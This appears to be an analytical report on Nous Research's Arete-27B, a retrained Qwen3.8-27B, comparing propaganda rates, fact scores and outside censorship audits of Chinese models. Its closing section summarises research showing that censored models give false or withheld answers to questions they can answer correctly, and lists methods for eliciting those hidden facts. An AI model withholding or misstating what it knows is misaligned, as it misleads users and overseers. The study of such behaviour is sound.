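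Nous tested the combination, and in the two benchmark comparisons that Razzaq reports, Arete performed about as well as the original Qwen or slightly better. Because these comparisons test the whole recipe, they can't show whether the low learning rate was necessary, or whether a higher one would have removed more of the official line without making the model worse. Finding out would take several runs that each changed one setting, which outsiders could afford at this price.

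Qwen3.8-27B can also read images. Nous froze the vision encoder, which converts an image into a form the language model can use, because the training data contained only text. The encoder works as before, but fine-tuning changed the language model that interprets its output, so Arete could still describe a photograph differently from Qwen. Neither of the two benchmark comparisons measures this.

Nous also disabled Qwen's multi-token-prediction head during training. This extra component speeds up text generation by predicting several tokens ahead, which the main model then checks together. If someone attached the original head to Arete, its predictions might match the retrained model's less often. The main model would reject the wrong predictions, so answers would probably be slower but no less accurate.

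## What changed in the answers and in general ability

Retraining almost eliminated the official line from the model's answers and raised its fact score, but more than a quarter of the answers still scored 0 for facts.

### The published scores

Nous Research published results for nine models, including Arete in two settings. The reasoning column shows whether the model worked through the question in writing before answering, which Nous calls "thinking".

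| Model | Developer | Reasoning | Temperature | Fact score (0–5) | Propaganda rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling (the teacher) | Thinking Machines Lab, US | Not stated | 0.6 | 3.96 ± 0.07 | 0.3% |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | Not stated | 0.6 | 3.65 ± 0.04 | 0.3% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | Meta, US | Not stated | 0.6 | 3.02 ± 0.05 | 0.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google, US | Not stated | 0.6 | 2.58 ± 0.05 | 0.5% |
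| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia, US | Off | 0.6 | 3.22 ± 0.02 | 0.6% |
| Arete-27B (provisional) | Nous Research, US | On | 0.6 | 3.07 ± 0.03 | 0.6% |
| Arete-27B | Nous Research, US | Off | 0 | 2.98 ± 0.03 | 0.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | Z.ai, China | Off | 0.6 | 3.10 ± 0.06 | 15% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek, China | Off | 0.6 | 2.39 ± 0.05 | 16% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba, China | Off | 0 | 2.32 ± 0.03 | 22% |

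The ± figures are standard deviations across the five runs. Nous capped answers at 32,000 tokens. The provisional row uses only two runs because Nous hadn't finished the other three when it published the table.

Nous ran the headline comparison, between Qwen3.8-27B and Arete with reasoning off, at temperature 0. For the other rows it used 0.6, at which the program picks each token partly at random, favouring the more probable ones. At 0.6, Arete's fact score is 2.88 ± 0.03 and Qwen's is 2.24 ± 0.05, a gain of 0.64 instead of 0.66, so the choice of temperature barely changes the measured effect of the retraining. It slightly favours Arete in comparisons with other companies' models, however. With both models at 0.6 and reasoning off, Arete trails GLM 5.3 by 0.22, not by the 0.12 in the table. The note under the table gives no propaganda rates for Arete and Qwen at 0.6.

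Turning reasoning on seems to help Arete slightly with facts. The difference in propaganda, 0.6% against 0.9%, is two or three answers, far too few to draw a conclusion from. The table includes Qwen only with reasoning off, so it doesn't show how much retraining changed the answers given with reasoning on.

The ± figures understate the uncertainty in the averages because they don't account for which questions Nous happened to write. Individual fact scores vary widely between 0 and 5, so another 803 prompts on the same subjects could plausibly shift a model's average by about 0.15 in either direction. The gain from 2.32 to 2.98 is much larger than that, but the gap between Arete and Meta's Muse Glimmer is smaller, and a new set of prompts could easily reverse their order.

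### Where the gain in facts came from

A rise of 0.66 could mean that most answers became a little more complete, or that a smaller number went from useless to good. Razzaq, citing Nous's model card, reports that the number of answers scoring 0 fell from 359 of 803 (45%) to 216 (27%), which helps to decide between these possibilities. Together with the averages, these counts give the average score of the other answers.

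| | Qwen3.8-27B | Arete-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Average fact score | 2.32 | 2.98 |
| Total points (average × 803) | 1,863 | 2,393 |
| Answers scoring 0 | 359 | 216 |
| Answers scoring 1 to 5 | 444 | 587 |
| Average of the answers scoring 1 to 5 | 4.20 | 4.08 |

Answers that scored above zero averaged about 4.20 before retraining and 4.08 afterwards, so the whole gain in the fact score came from fewer zeros. If that average had stayed at 4.20, the drop in zeros would have raised the score by 0.75. The fall to 4.08 reduced that gain by 0.09.

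The calculation assumes that the zero counts and the averages describe the same runs. Each model answered every prompt five times, so a count out of 803 must come from one run or from some way of combining the five. If it comes from one run, the results of 4.20 and 4.08 could each be off by about 0.05. The true fall could then be larger or smaller, but an error of that size couldn't hide a rise big enough to explain the gain.

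The fall could have happened even if Arete did no worse on questions Qwen could already answer. If the 444 answers that already scored above 0 kept their average of 4.20, the 143 additional ones would have to average about 3.7 to produce Arete's total. This is plausible, since the questions Qwen had failed completely were probably harder or more sensitive than the rest.

The pattern also makes it less likely that Arete gained points just by writing more. Length could have helped because the fact score favours long answers and Nous trained Arete on answers of nearly 700 words. But longer answers should also have picked up extra facts on the questions that Qwen had partly answered, and the average score on those questions didn't rise. Length may still have raised some answers from a 0 by adding one relevant fact.

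### Most of the zeros were not propaganda

The propaganda rates work out to about 177 of Qwen's answers and 7 of Arete's. Qwen scored 0 for facts on 359 answers, so even if all 177 were among them, about half of the zeros must have had some other cause. The true share is probably higher, because some propaganda answers also state the facts. Of Arete's 216 zeros, at least 209, or 97%, contained no propaganda that the judge could quote.

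These other zeros include refusals, deflections and answers that missed every required fact. They also include answers that contradicted a fact without following the official line. For example, an answer with no political slant could score 0 for naming the wrong court for a trial.

The retraining removed about 170 propaganda answers but only 143 zeros. Some of the 170 may have already stated the facts and lost only their praise for the government. Others may have gone from a false account to an honest answer that lacked the facts. The published totals don't separate these cases. If roughly 150 or more of Qwen's propaganda answers had replaced the facts with the official line, the number of other zeros didn't fall, and Nous removed the false accounts but made no net progress on refusals and missing facts.

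Someone with the judge's marks for each fact could settle this by comparing Qwen's and Arete's answers to each of the 177 prompts. Counting outright refusals before and after the retraining would be just as useful, because Nous set out to remove refusals, among other faults.

### Freedom of expression

The largest change was on freedom of expression, the only one of the seven categories for which Razzaq gives separate figures. Retraining raised Qwen's average fact score there from 0.89 to 2.44 and cut its propaganda rate from 60% to 1%. The 1.55-point gain in fact score is more than twice the gain across all prompts. This is also the most convincing part of the result, because the broad definition of propaganda is least problematic on this subject.

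Qwen also gave the official line much more often on some subjects than on others. If a seventh of the prompts were about freedom of expression, the 60% rate on that subject would account for 69 of Qwen's 177 propaganda answers, and the rate on all the other prompts would be about 16%. The overall rate of 22% therefore understates how often Qwen answered questions about censorship with propaganda, and overstates how often it did so on milder subjects.

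Arete's fact score on freedom of expression is below its overall average of 2.98, although hardly any propaganda remains. If its non-zero answers averaged about the same here as elsewhere, around 40% of its answers in this category scored 0, down from nearly 80% for Qwen. By that estimate, the share scoring 0 fell by about 39 percentage points, while the share containing propaganda fell by 59. As in the overall results, some of the answers that no longer contain propaganda either already had the facts or still lack them.

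### How much of the remainder is missing knowledge

Of the 803 prompts, 564 ask for a documented fact, and a 27-billion-parameter model can't store every detail of every Chinese regulation. Western models of similar size give a rough idea of how well such a model does when its developer had no reason to hide anything. Muse Glimmer 30B scored 3.02 and Gemma 4 31B scored 2.58. Arete scored between 2.88 and 3.07 depending on the settings, which is at or near the top of that range.

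Nous Research's table doesn't list the number of zeros for the two Western models. If their non-zero answers averaged 4.1, like Arete's, Muse Glimmer would have had about 210 zeros and Gemma about 300. On that assumption, Arete's 216 zeros are normal for a model of this size and Qwen's 359 were well above normal. Most of Arete's zeros then probably reflect facts the model never learned or didn't treat as relevant enough to include.

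Arete could match the Western models, Muse Glimmer and Gemma, and still be withholding something, because Qwen may have learned more about China in pretraining than they did. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, found that earlier Qwen3 models sometimes answer censored questions correctly, which suggests that those models had the knowledge and usually suppressed it. A similar check on Arete would be to ask the same question many times at a higher temperature and see whether a missing fact ever appears. A fact that appears in one answer out of twenty is probably stored in the weights, but one that never appears may well be absent.

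The comparison with Inkling also suggests that knowledge is the main limit. Training on Inkling's answers closed about 97% of the gap between Qwen and Inkling in propaganda rate but only 37% of the gap in fact score, with all three models at temperature 0.6. A smaller model can apparently learn from examples how to describe a government's conduct much more easily than thousands of separate facts, especially when the examples may not contain the facts being tested.

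For many users, missing facts are easier to work around than a model's adoption of the official line. A developer can connect the model to a search engine or give it the relevant documents, and it can then report facts it never learned. Search less reliably corrects a model that adopts the official line, because the model may read an accurate article and still present the government's account as the truth.

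### Facts and framing can come apart

GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, states slightly more of the required facts than Arete does, so someone choosing a model by fact score alone would pick GLM. But about 120 of its 803 answers, or one in seven, contain propaganda. Gemma's answers contain almost no propaganda, but its fact score is much lower.

GLM's combination of scores could arise in two ways. It may state the facts and then defend the government, which does not lower its fact score. Or it may give detailed, accurate answers on most subjects and deny the facts on certain others. If all of its propaganda answers scored 0 for facts, its remaining answers would average 3.65, the same as Mistral Large 4's average across the whole test. Either way, a lack of information does not explain GLM's propaganda. A related model, GLM-5.3 Flash, can give very direct answers. When Ozerov asked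 it whether China violates human rights, it began its answer with "Yes" and cited documentation by the United Nations, journalists and academic researchers.

Retraining GLM in the same way might therefore produce a better-informed model than Arete. Nous has not shown this, but the scores suggest that GLM could give more information once the official line is removed.

### General ability

Nous also needed to check that the retraining hadn't made the model worse at ordinary work. Razzaq reports two benchmarks from the model card.

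| Benchmark | Qwen3.8-27B | Arete-27B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Bench | 65.77% | 65.60% | −0.17 points |
| Terminal-Bench-2.1 | 67% | 70% | +3 points |

Hermes Bench appears to be Nous's own test of how well a model works as an agent, using software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. The name matches Hermes Agent, and Razzaq concludes from the results that developers keep "Qwen-class agentic skill". Nous calls the 0.17-point difference noise, which is reasonable for a change this small.

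Terminal-Bench gives a model a command line on an isolated computer and a job to do, such as building a program or repairing a faulty setup. Automated tests then check whether the job is done. This is a demanding way to look for damage from the retraining, because one wrong command early in a job can ruin everything that follows. Nous ran both models in its own harness, the software that passes tasks to the model and carries out its commands. Scores from another harness could differ, but the comparison is fair as long as both models used the same one.

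Nous claims no credit for the three-point gain, with good reason. Its training examples were answers to political questions, which are unlikely to improve a model's ability to repair a server. The gain is also small enough to be luck. Terminal-Bench 2.0 had 89 tasks, and if version 2.1 has about as many, three points is about three tasks. With one attempt at each, a score near 67% has a standard error of about five points. Because of that uncertainty, the result can rule out serious damage but not a loss of a few points.

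A score of 67% doesn't mean that Qwen can do two thirds of the terminal work a company might give it. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured the same model at just 5.6 on Terminal Bench 4.0, according to PyTorchKR's *RadixArk, 과제 1,200개 강화학습만으로 Qwen3.8-27B를 다듬은 DaisyRose-27B 공개 (feat. Miles)* (2026), an article about another company's retraining of Qwen3.8-27B. That version is a different test, so the two scores aren't comparable. The older version is arguably better for finding damage, since a model that scores 5.6 can't fall much further. But slight damage may show first on long and difficult tasks, and Nous's two results provide little evidence about those.

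Together, the benchmarks are good evidence that Arete can replace Qwen as an agent in English. This use matters most to Nous, whose customers run models inside Hermes Agent. The evidence that Arete can replace Qwen for other uses is weaker.

### Abilities without a before-and-after test

No published test compares Arete and Qwen in Chinese. The training examples and every evaluation prompt were in English. Training on those examples could have slightly weakened the model's Chinese or made it more likely to slip into English, which would matter to a company that uses Qwen to answer Chinese customers. Nous's figures also don't show whether the political change carries over into Chinese. The anoni.net community's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports that another company, Interpretic AI, measured censorship in Qwen3.8-27B's Chinese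 answers.

The retraining may also have weakened the model's handling of long documents. Qwen3.8-27B can take in 262,144 tokens at once, roughly the length of two novels. Nous trained with a limit of about 64,000 tokens, and its average example had only 915. The model therefore got almost no practice with long texts during retraining, which changed the same weights it uses to read them. The low learning rate makes severe damage unlikely, but a law firm that wants to search a 200,000-token contract has reason to test Arete on that task first.

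There is also no test comparing the model's image understanding before and after retraining. Testing it on photographs of protests or political leaders would be especially useful, because the model could still repeat the official line when responding to images even if it no longer does so when answering written questions.

The most important omission may be a test of safety refusals, such as declining to help someone make a weapon. Nous wanted the model to discuss Chinese politics openly, but the training could also have taught it to refuse less in general. It might equally have had no such effect, since explaining a newspaper's closure is very different from explaining how to make a nerve agent. Running both models on a standard set of harmful requests would take a few hours and show which happened.

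## What other tests of Chinese models find, and what Nous's test leaves out

In late October 2026, a week before Nous released Arete, Interpretic AI published a much worse result for the original Qwen3.8-27B. Interpretic, which offers its own modified version of the model, tested the original with political questions in Chinese. A language model judged 98 of the 113 answers to sensitive questions (86.7%) censored, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*. Nous's figure for the same model is 22%. Both figures could be right, because the two companies asked different questions in different languages and counted different things as failures.

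### Why the rates differ so much

Interpretic took its questions from *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026), a study in PNAS Nexus. Pan and Xu compiled 145 questions from events that the Chinese government had censored on social media, events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked. They mostly looked for subjects the government suppresses, such as protests and jailed dissidents. Nous's prompts also cover milder subjects, such as pollution rules, where there is far less for a model to withhold.

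In Nous's test, Qwen's propaganda rate in English was 60% on freedom of expression, the category closest to Pan and Xu's questions. Changing the subject alone therefore covers more than half of the gap between 22% and 86.7%. The comparison is rough because the two sets of questions still differ, but it suggests that language isn't the main reason for the gap.

A small informal test suggests the same. In the forum post *Iva's Shortform*, Iva had Anthropic's model Claude write 21 questions that are politically sensitive in China and then analyse an older and larger Qwen model's answers. Claude found a pro-Party bias in 19 of the 21 answers in both English and Chinese. Twenty-one questions are too few to establish an exact rate, but they show that pointed questions can produce a very high rate of bias in English.

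Results also depend on how a test treats refusals. In Nous's test a refusal gets the best possible propaganda score, whereas a judge looking for censorship would normally count it as a failure. If Nous had counted every answer with a fact score of 0, Qwen's rate would have been 45% instead of 22%, but that would include answers where the model simply didn't know the facts. Hirundo, a company that evaluates and modifies open-weight models, used a broad definition covering censorship, bias and propaganda, and got 46.6% for a Qwen model built for programming on its own 500 questions.

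| Test | Model | Language | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nous Research, all subjects | Qwen3.8-27B | English | Adopting the official line | 22% |
| Nous Research, all subjects | Qwen3.8-27B | English | Fact score of 0 | 45% |
| Nous Research, freedom of expression | Qwen3.8-27B | English | Adopting the official line | 60% |
| Interpretic AI | Qwen3.8-27B | Chinese | Censored answer | 86.7% |
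| Iva | Qwen3-235B | English | Pro-Party bias | 90% |
| Iva | Qwen3-235B | Chinese | Pro-Party bias | 90% |

Interpretic's figure is also harder to check than Nous's because Interpretic doesn't name the judge or say whether anyone compared a sample of the grades with human grades.

The numbers differ again when a test measures balance. In September 2026 the German company Aleph Alpha published results for 967 hand-picked questions on subjects such as Tiananmen Square, Xinjiang and internet censorship. Its grading system classed each answer as a balanced account, a statement of the Party's position, an evasion or a refusal. Six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers to between 17% and 41% of the questions, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech news article. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of the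 questions, and all of those refusals would have counted in its favour on Nous's propaganda measure.

The other 59% to 83% of answers were not necessarily propaganda or censorship. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, an American model that doesn't have to satisfy a Chinese regulator, gave balanced answers to only 70% of the same questions, and Mistral Small did so for 92%. Jarvis AI also points out that Aleph Alpha sells "sovereign" AI to governments and companies, so it benefits when Chinese competitors look bad.

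Some testers start from a false claim and see whether the model corrects it. *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit* (Lin and Sadeghi, 2025) tested five Chinese chatbots, including Qwen, and found that they failed to give accurate information 60% of the time. The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models* reports that the audit used ten claims from media linked to the Chinese state and counted not correcting a claim as a failure. With only ten claims, the result depends heavily on which ones the auditors chose.

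Each of these rates describes one set of questions under one definition, so none is the true rate for Chinese models. The most meaningful comparisons are between models, or between languages, within a single test.

### The effect of asking in Chinese

Pan and Xu asked nine models each question in 100 separate conversations. In Chinese, the refusal rate was about 60% for BaiChuan, 36% for DeepSeek, 32% for Baidu's Ernie Bot and 10% for ChatGLM. None of the five American models had a rate above 2.8%. Pan and Xu also counted completely inaccurate answers, such as one that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist working on nuclear weapons. The rate was about 22% for DeepSeek, against 6% to 10% for the American models.

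Models refused more often in Chinese, but the difference between the two languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The gap between Chinese and American models shrank on 30 less sensitive questions. Both results are evidence against the idea that Chinese models refuse simply because they learned from Chinese text. Pan and Xu think deliberate compliance with the rules is the likelier explanation, although they caution that a comparison of existing models can't prove it.

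Other researchers have found much larger effects of language when they measured official framing instead of refusals. In November 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured the share of Communist Party talking points that answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with. The share was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and close to nothing in Spanish and Arabic. In an earlier evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Party narratives as American models did. CAISI has a political interest in such findings, and its announcement quotes the US commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But that interest can't easily explain why the same model's answers differ between languages.

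Testing a Chinese model only in English can make a serious problem look minor. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a study from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), tested four Chinese models with the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and entities, and measured how often material about China displaced the answer. On the ten most affected topics, this happened in 24% of answers in English and 59% in Mandarin. For Z.ai's GLM-5, the rate was 8% in English and 62% in Mandarin.

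Qwen 3.5 was the exception, at roughly 14% in both languages. If Qwen3.8-27B behaves the same way, Nous missed little by testing in English. But CEIAS measured one specific behaviour, bringing China into answers about other countries, and ran each question once through OpenRouter, a service whose hosts may add their own instructions. SpeechMap, a public research project that tested the Qwen3 generation in 2025, however, found differences between languages, with censorship most thorough in Chinese, also present in English, and patchy in Finnish.

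American models' answers also change with the language. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, describes a study in the journal Nature in which researchers asked several American models the same political questions in both languages. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. These figures don't measure how much more favourable the answers were, so even the 88.2% rate could reflect many small shifts in tone. Ozerov found that most models answered more favourably in response to questions in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, than to questions in English, Russian or Spanish, and that the differences were much larger in Chinese models than in American ones.

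The Nature study suggests why. It found signs that the American models had learned from Chinese state media, since they could reproduce distinctive phrases from it. The researchers also trained an older Llama model on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state, and its answers became more favourable to Beijing nearly 80% of the time. Chinese-language training text about Chinese politics includes a good deal of state media, which a model may draw on more when it writes in Chinese.

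A model's country of origin does little to prevent bias about Taiwan. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 17 models on Taiwan's sovereignty and found that 15 took measurably different positions in Chinese and English. Only GPT-4o Mini got full marks in both languages.

Nous both trained and tested Arete in English. Models often carry over what they learn in one language to others, so the retraining may well have improved Arete's Chinese answers too. But GLM-5 shows that a model can still answer very differently in two languages, so someone in Taipei who asks Arete about Taiwan in Chinese can't infer from the 0.9% what kind of answer to expect.

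### Who is asking, and for what

Nous gives each model a single question and no information about the user. Ozerov added a system prompt, which is text placed before the user's question, saying that a company in a particular country was using the model internally. Placing the company in the United States generally made answers less favourable to China, and placing it in mainland China made some models' answers more favourable. Ozerov's explanation is that models predict what sort of answer the user expects, using language as one of the clues.

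If that is right, an English question with no other context is close to the easiest case for a model trained to be frank with Westerners. Arete might have learned to drop the official line altogether, or only when the user seems to be a Westerner. Telling the model that it works for a firm in Shanghai, then asking it the same 803 questions, would help show which it learned.

The answer format can also change the result. When Ozerov limited models to yes or no, the results shifted, sometimes substantially, and the models reasoned more about what the tester expected. Nous lets models answer freely, which is better than a questionnaire in this respect because it is closer to ordinary use and probably reveals less about what the tester expects.

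The 22% may be too high for people who use Qwen as an agent. Ozerov ran Chinese models inside two harnesses for coding agents, and refusals, endorsements of official positions and pro-China lean typically fell. If Qwen3.8-27B behaves the same way, a customer running the original in Hermes Agent would see less propaganda than Nous measured, and would gain less by switching to Arete. But people read an agent's work less closely than a chatbot's answer, and Ozerov found that some models, including a recent OpenAI image model, inserted terms implying that Taiwan is part of China into routine work without being asked about Taiwan's status.

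Nous asks models for facts and interpretations, not for help with political activity. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, tested for such help by asking ten commercial models to write political criticism. Osmonbekov reports that they refused 34% of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about five freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and wrote all five about Donald Trump. A model could therefore do well on Nous's test by explaining how China restricts protest and still refuse to help a protester.

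Chinese models can also repeat the official line in answers about other countries. Aleph Alpha asked Qwen 3.6 about censorship in the United States. According to Jarvis AI, the model began with a fairly balanced description and ended by defending China's approach to governing the internet. In the CEIAS study, Kimi K2.5 was asked how Australia views the international order, and its answer mostly praised Chinese diplomacy. Nous's test would probably miss such answers because it is built around Chinese laws and events.

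Nous's test would also miss some of what a model does with a very open question, where the model can choose which facts to mention. For example, the China Media Project asked Qwen about China's international reputation. Qwen answered with a list of achievements, but polling by the Pew Research Center in 2025 found that views of China were broadly negative around the world, though improving. Nous fixes the relevant facts in advance, which makes grading easier but tends to produce narrower questions.

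### Slants that Nous's judge doesn't look for

Nous's propaganda score covers only the Chinese state's line. The Estonian test of 60 models on Russian propaganda shows that resistance to one government's propaganda doesn't guarantee resistance to another's. The Decoder reports that Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus was among the best models in that test, just behind Anthropic's and Nvidia's, while Mistral's were in the bottom third. On Nous's test, Mistral Large 4 shares the lowest propaganda rate and Qwen3.8-27B has the highest. The two tests used different models from each company, but a buyer could be badly misled by treating Nous's table as a general ranking of resistance to propaganda.

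The language of the question seems to matter for Russian propaganda too. StopFake, a fact-checking site, describes an audit in which Policy Genome asked six models seven questions about the war in Ukraine. DeepSeek's answers in English and Ukrainian were largely accurate, but several of its answers in Russian endorsed the Kremlin's claims.

Nous's test also can't detect bias against China. An answer can score 0 for propaganda whether it is neutral or hostile to China. In the invented Harbour Post case, an answer that stated all three required facts but added, without evidence, that the police had tortured the editor would score 5 for facts and 0 for propaganda. So the scores wouldn't show whether retraining had made Arete prone to making unfounded accusations against China.

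Vals AI's measure of pro-China lean runs from −1 to +1, so it can register criticism as well as praise. But Ozerov counts an answer as pro-China if it agrees with official positions or describes the government in terms a Western liberal democrat would consider favourable. An accurate remark about a successful policy could therefore raise a model's score, which means the midpoint isn't neutral in every sense.

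A better check on overcorrection would be to ask matching questions about other countries. CTGT, a San Francisco company, used a similar method to study whether censorship passes from one model to another. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that CTGT used 152 pairs of prompts, each with a question about China and a similar one that didn't mention it. Models from xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic judged the answers. Nous could ask why a newspaper closed in China and why one closed elsewhere, with equally good evidence in both cases, to see whether Arete blames the government more readily in the Chinese case.

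### How independent the result is

Nous wrote the test and chose both the judge and the teacher, and its training prompts cover the same seven topics as the test. Developers usually test their own models, and nothing here suggests that Nous rigged the outcome, but its idea of a good answer shaped both the training and the test. If Nous overlooked something, such as bias against China or answers in Chinese, the test won't reveal any problems there that the training failed to correct.

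Vals AI's main chart lists 25 models, apparently from most to least pro-China. Qwen3.8 Max, a larger relative of the model that Nous retrained, is second. Inkling, the teacher, is 19th, and Grok 4.7, the judge, is last.

Grok's position describes how it answers questions, not how it grades other models. Still, the model most critical of China may be more likely than others to classify a neutral remark as an endorsement. Grok may therefore have overstated Qwen's propaganda rate more than Arete's, because Qwen's answers probably contain more borderline remarks about the government. If a more lenient judge had rejected a third of Grok's findings against Qwen and none of those against Arete, Qwen's rate would be about 15% instead of 22%, and retraining would still have removed 94% of the propaganda.

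There is also a case for a judge like Grok. A judge that shared some of the Chinese government's assumptions might miss them in an answer, which would make both models look better than they are. If Grok tends to overcount propaganda, Arete's 0.9% is more likely to be too high than too low, at least for answers in English. CTGT's approach of using judges from several companies would be best, because it would show how much the result depends on any one judge.

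Inkling's position in the chart suggests that Nous didn't pick an extreme teacher. Six models are less pro-China, including three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, but the usual terms for closed models would have ruled those out as teachers. Arete may have picked up some of Inkling's lean along with its facts. Vals AI published its study on 12 October, before Arete existed, so the study has no score for it. The study did test some other retrained versions of Qwen, and their retraining had worked less completely than Nous reports for Arete.

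The outside tests also make Nous's rejection of Nvidia's Nemotron easier to understand. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning is 12th in Vals AI's chart, well above Inkling. Aleph Alpha found the Party line in 17% of Nemotron Cascade 2's answers. It links this to about 3,500 training examples written by DeepSeek and Qwen models, out of 9.3 million, though Jarvis AI rightly treats this as an interpretation, not proof. Nemotron 3 Ultra, which Nous considered, scored only 0.6% on Nous's test. Either it is better than the other Nemotron models, or Nous's questions are too mild to bring out the behaviour.

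Nous and Vals AI broadly agree on the four models that both tested. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3, which had propaganda rates of 16% and 15% on Nous's test, are fifth and sixth in Vals AI's chart. Mistral Large 4 and Inkling, both at 0.3%, are 15th and 19th. Four models are too few to validate Nous's test, and most of the agreement comes from the gap between Chinese and Western models. But Ozerov used different questions and several languages, so the agreement is some evidence that Nous's results reflect a real difference between models and not just its choice of prompts.

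Nous's test also avoids some common weaknesses. In *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, Greene and Shapiro criticise earlier evaluations for using few questions, building them by opaque methods and neglecting important sources of uncertainty. Nous's test has more than five times as many questions as Pan and Xu's. Nous Research also published the whole test, including each prompt's source article and the judge's instructions, but it dealt less well with uncertainty.

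Nous published its test, but a month after the release, nobody outside Nous seems to have rerun it. A rerun would be useful even with one run instead of five, which would produce 1,606 answers from the two models on all 803 prompts. A second judge could also grade the same answers Grok graded. Translating the prompts into Chinese would fill the test's largest gap.

Pan and Xu's 145 public questions would be an even more independent check, because Nous had no part in writing them. Interpretic's 86.7% is already a rough baseline in Chinese. Asking Qwen3.8-27B and Arete these questions in both languages, with the same judge throughout, would also separate the effect of language from the effect of the questions, which the existing tests of Qwen3.8-27B can't do.

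## Whether the state-aligned behaviour is shallow

Nous Research also argues that the state-aligned behaviour of Chinese models in general is shallow, because the bias is "applied late" and "applied thin". On this view, Qwen learned about the world in pretraining much as a Western model does, Alibaba added the official line near the end, and a short round of further training was enough to remove it. If Nous is right, a company can adopt the strongest Chinese model, retrain it with a day of computing and stop worrying about its origin.

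Calling the behaviour "shallow" implies that it came from Alibaba's post-training rather than from pretraining, that Qwen's weights still hold the facts it withheld or denied, and that a small amount of training removes the behaviour for good. Any of these could be true without the others. A model might absorb the official line from newspapers in pretraining and learn the facts as well, or a developer might add a bias late but train it in so thoroughly that it returns after retraining.

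### What a cheap fine-tune can prove

Nous trained Qwen on about one token for every 680,000 that Alibaba had used to pretrain the Qwen3 generation. This ratio isn't strong evidence that the state-aligned behaviour was shallow, because nearly all post-training is tiny compared with pretraining. Someone could train Qwen to answer every question like a pirate with far fewer examples, and that wouldn't show that its ordinary English had been shallow.

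The Llama experiment in *State media control influences large language models*, the Nature study discussed earlier, supports the same point with a political example. The original Llama 2 13B answered yes when asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. After further pretraining on 64,000 state-scripted news articles, it answered that China is a democratic country. The shift towards pro-Beijing answers was already clear after 6,400 articles, less than a quarter of the number of examples Nous used.

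Llama's first answer presumably came from its pretraining text, since Meta had little reason to add a position on China's political system afterwards, but a modest amount of training overturned it. So how easily an answer can be changed doesn't reliably show when the model learned it. Llama 2 is only loosely comparable to Qwen, because it is an old model with little Chinese in its training data, which may have made its Chinese answers unusually easy to change.

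Arete's scores also can't show where in the model the behaviour was, because Nous trained every weight in the language model. Removing the behaviour by changing only a few weights would be better evidence that it was shallow. Interpretic AI may have done this. According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, Interpretic's "targeted weight edit" reduced the number of censored answers from 98 to 4 out of 113. But Interpretic has published neither a paper nor code for the edit, so outsiders can't tell how much of the model it changed. The company also warns that a substantive answer isn't necessarily correct.

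The training examples are Inkling's answers, which are full of facts about the subjects on which Nous tested Arete. When Arete gives a better answer than Qwen, it may be using facts Qwen had already learned or facts Arete learned from Inkling. Telling these apart requires training examples that contain no information about China.

Describing the behaviour as a layer is also misleading. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, rejects the idea that fine-tuning is a removable filter on a neutral core. Fine-tuning writes new habits into the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. Lin is mainly discussing training that makes models helpful and safe, but the point applies equally to Alibaba's post-training and to Nous's. Nous could only train the weights further, which might have weakened the old behaviour or taught the model a new one for prompts that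 resemble the training examples.

Lin's argument is conceptual, however, and doesn't rule out a practical version of Nous's claim. Two behaviours can share weights and still change separately. Arete's propaganda rate fell sharply while its agent scores barely changed, which suggests that repeating the official line was at least separable from the ability to use software tools.

### Qwen often has the facts it withholds

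Much better evidence for the knowledge claim comes from Casademunt and colleagues, who used censored Chinese models to test methods for getting honest answers. Most earlier studies of this kind had trained models to lie or keep secrets for the experiment. Chinese models didn't need this training, because they often give false answers to questions that they can also answer correctly.

The researchers had a language model write 960 questions on 12 subjects, including Tiananmen Square, the Falun Gong religious movement and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. They kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, used 10 to adjust their methods and tested on the other 90. To make an answer key, they asked the American model GPT-4.1-mini each question 20 times and kept the facts that it stated at least three times and that another model confirmed, which came to more than 1,500. They then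 asked two Qwen3 models each question ten times, and a judge marked every fact as stated, missing or contradicted, much as Grok does in Nous's test.

| Method | What it involves | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text completion | Dropping the formatting that marks a chat, and having the model continue a document that contrasts a censored AI with an unbiased one | More facts than any other method that supplies an opening |
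| Examples in the prompt | Putting 16 accurate answers to unrelated questions before the sensitive one | Consistently very effective, though more than 16 examples helped less |
| Honesty fine-tuning | Training the model on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects | More facts from both models, above all the smaller one |
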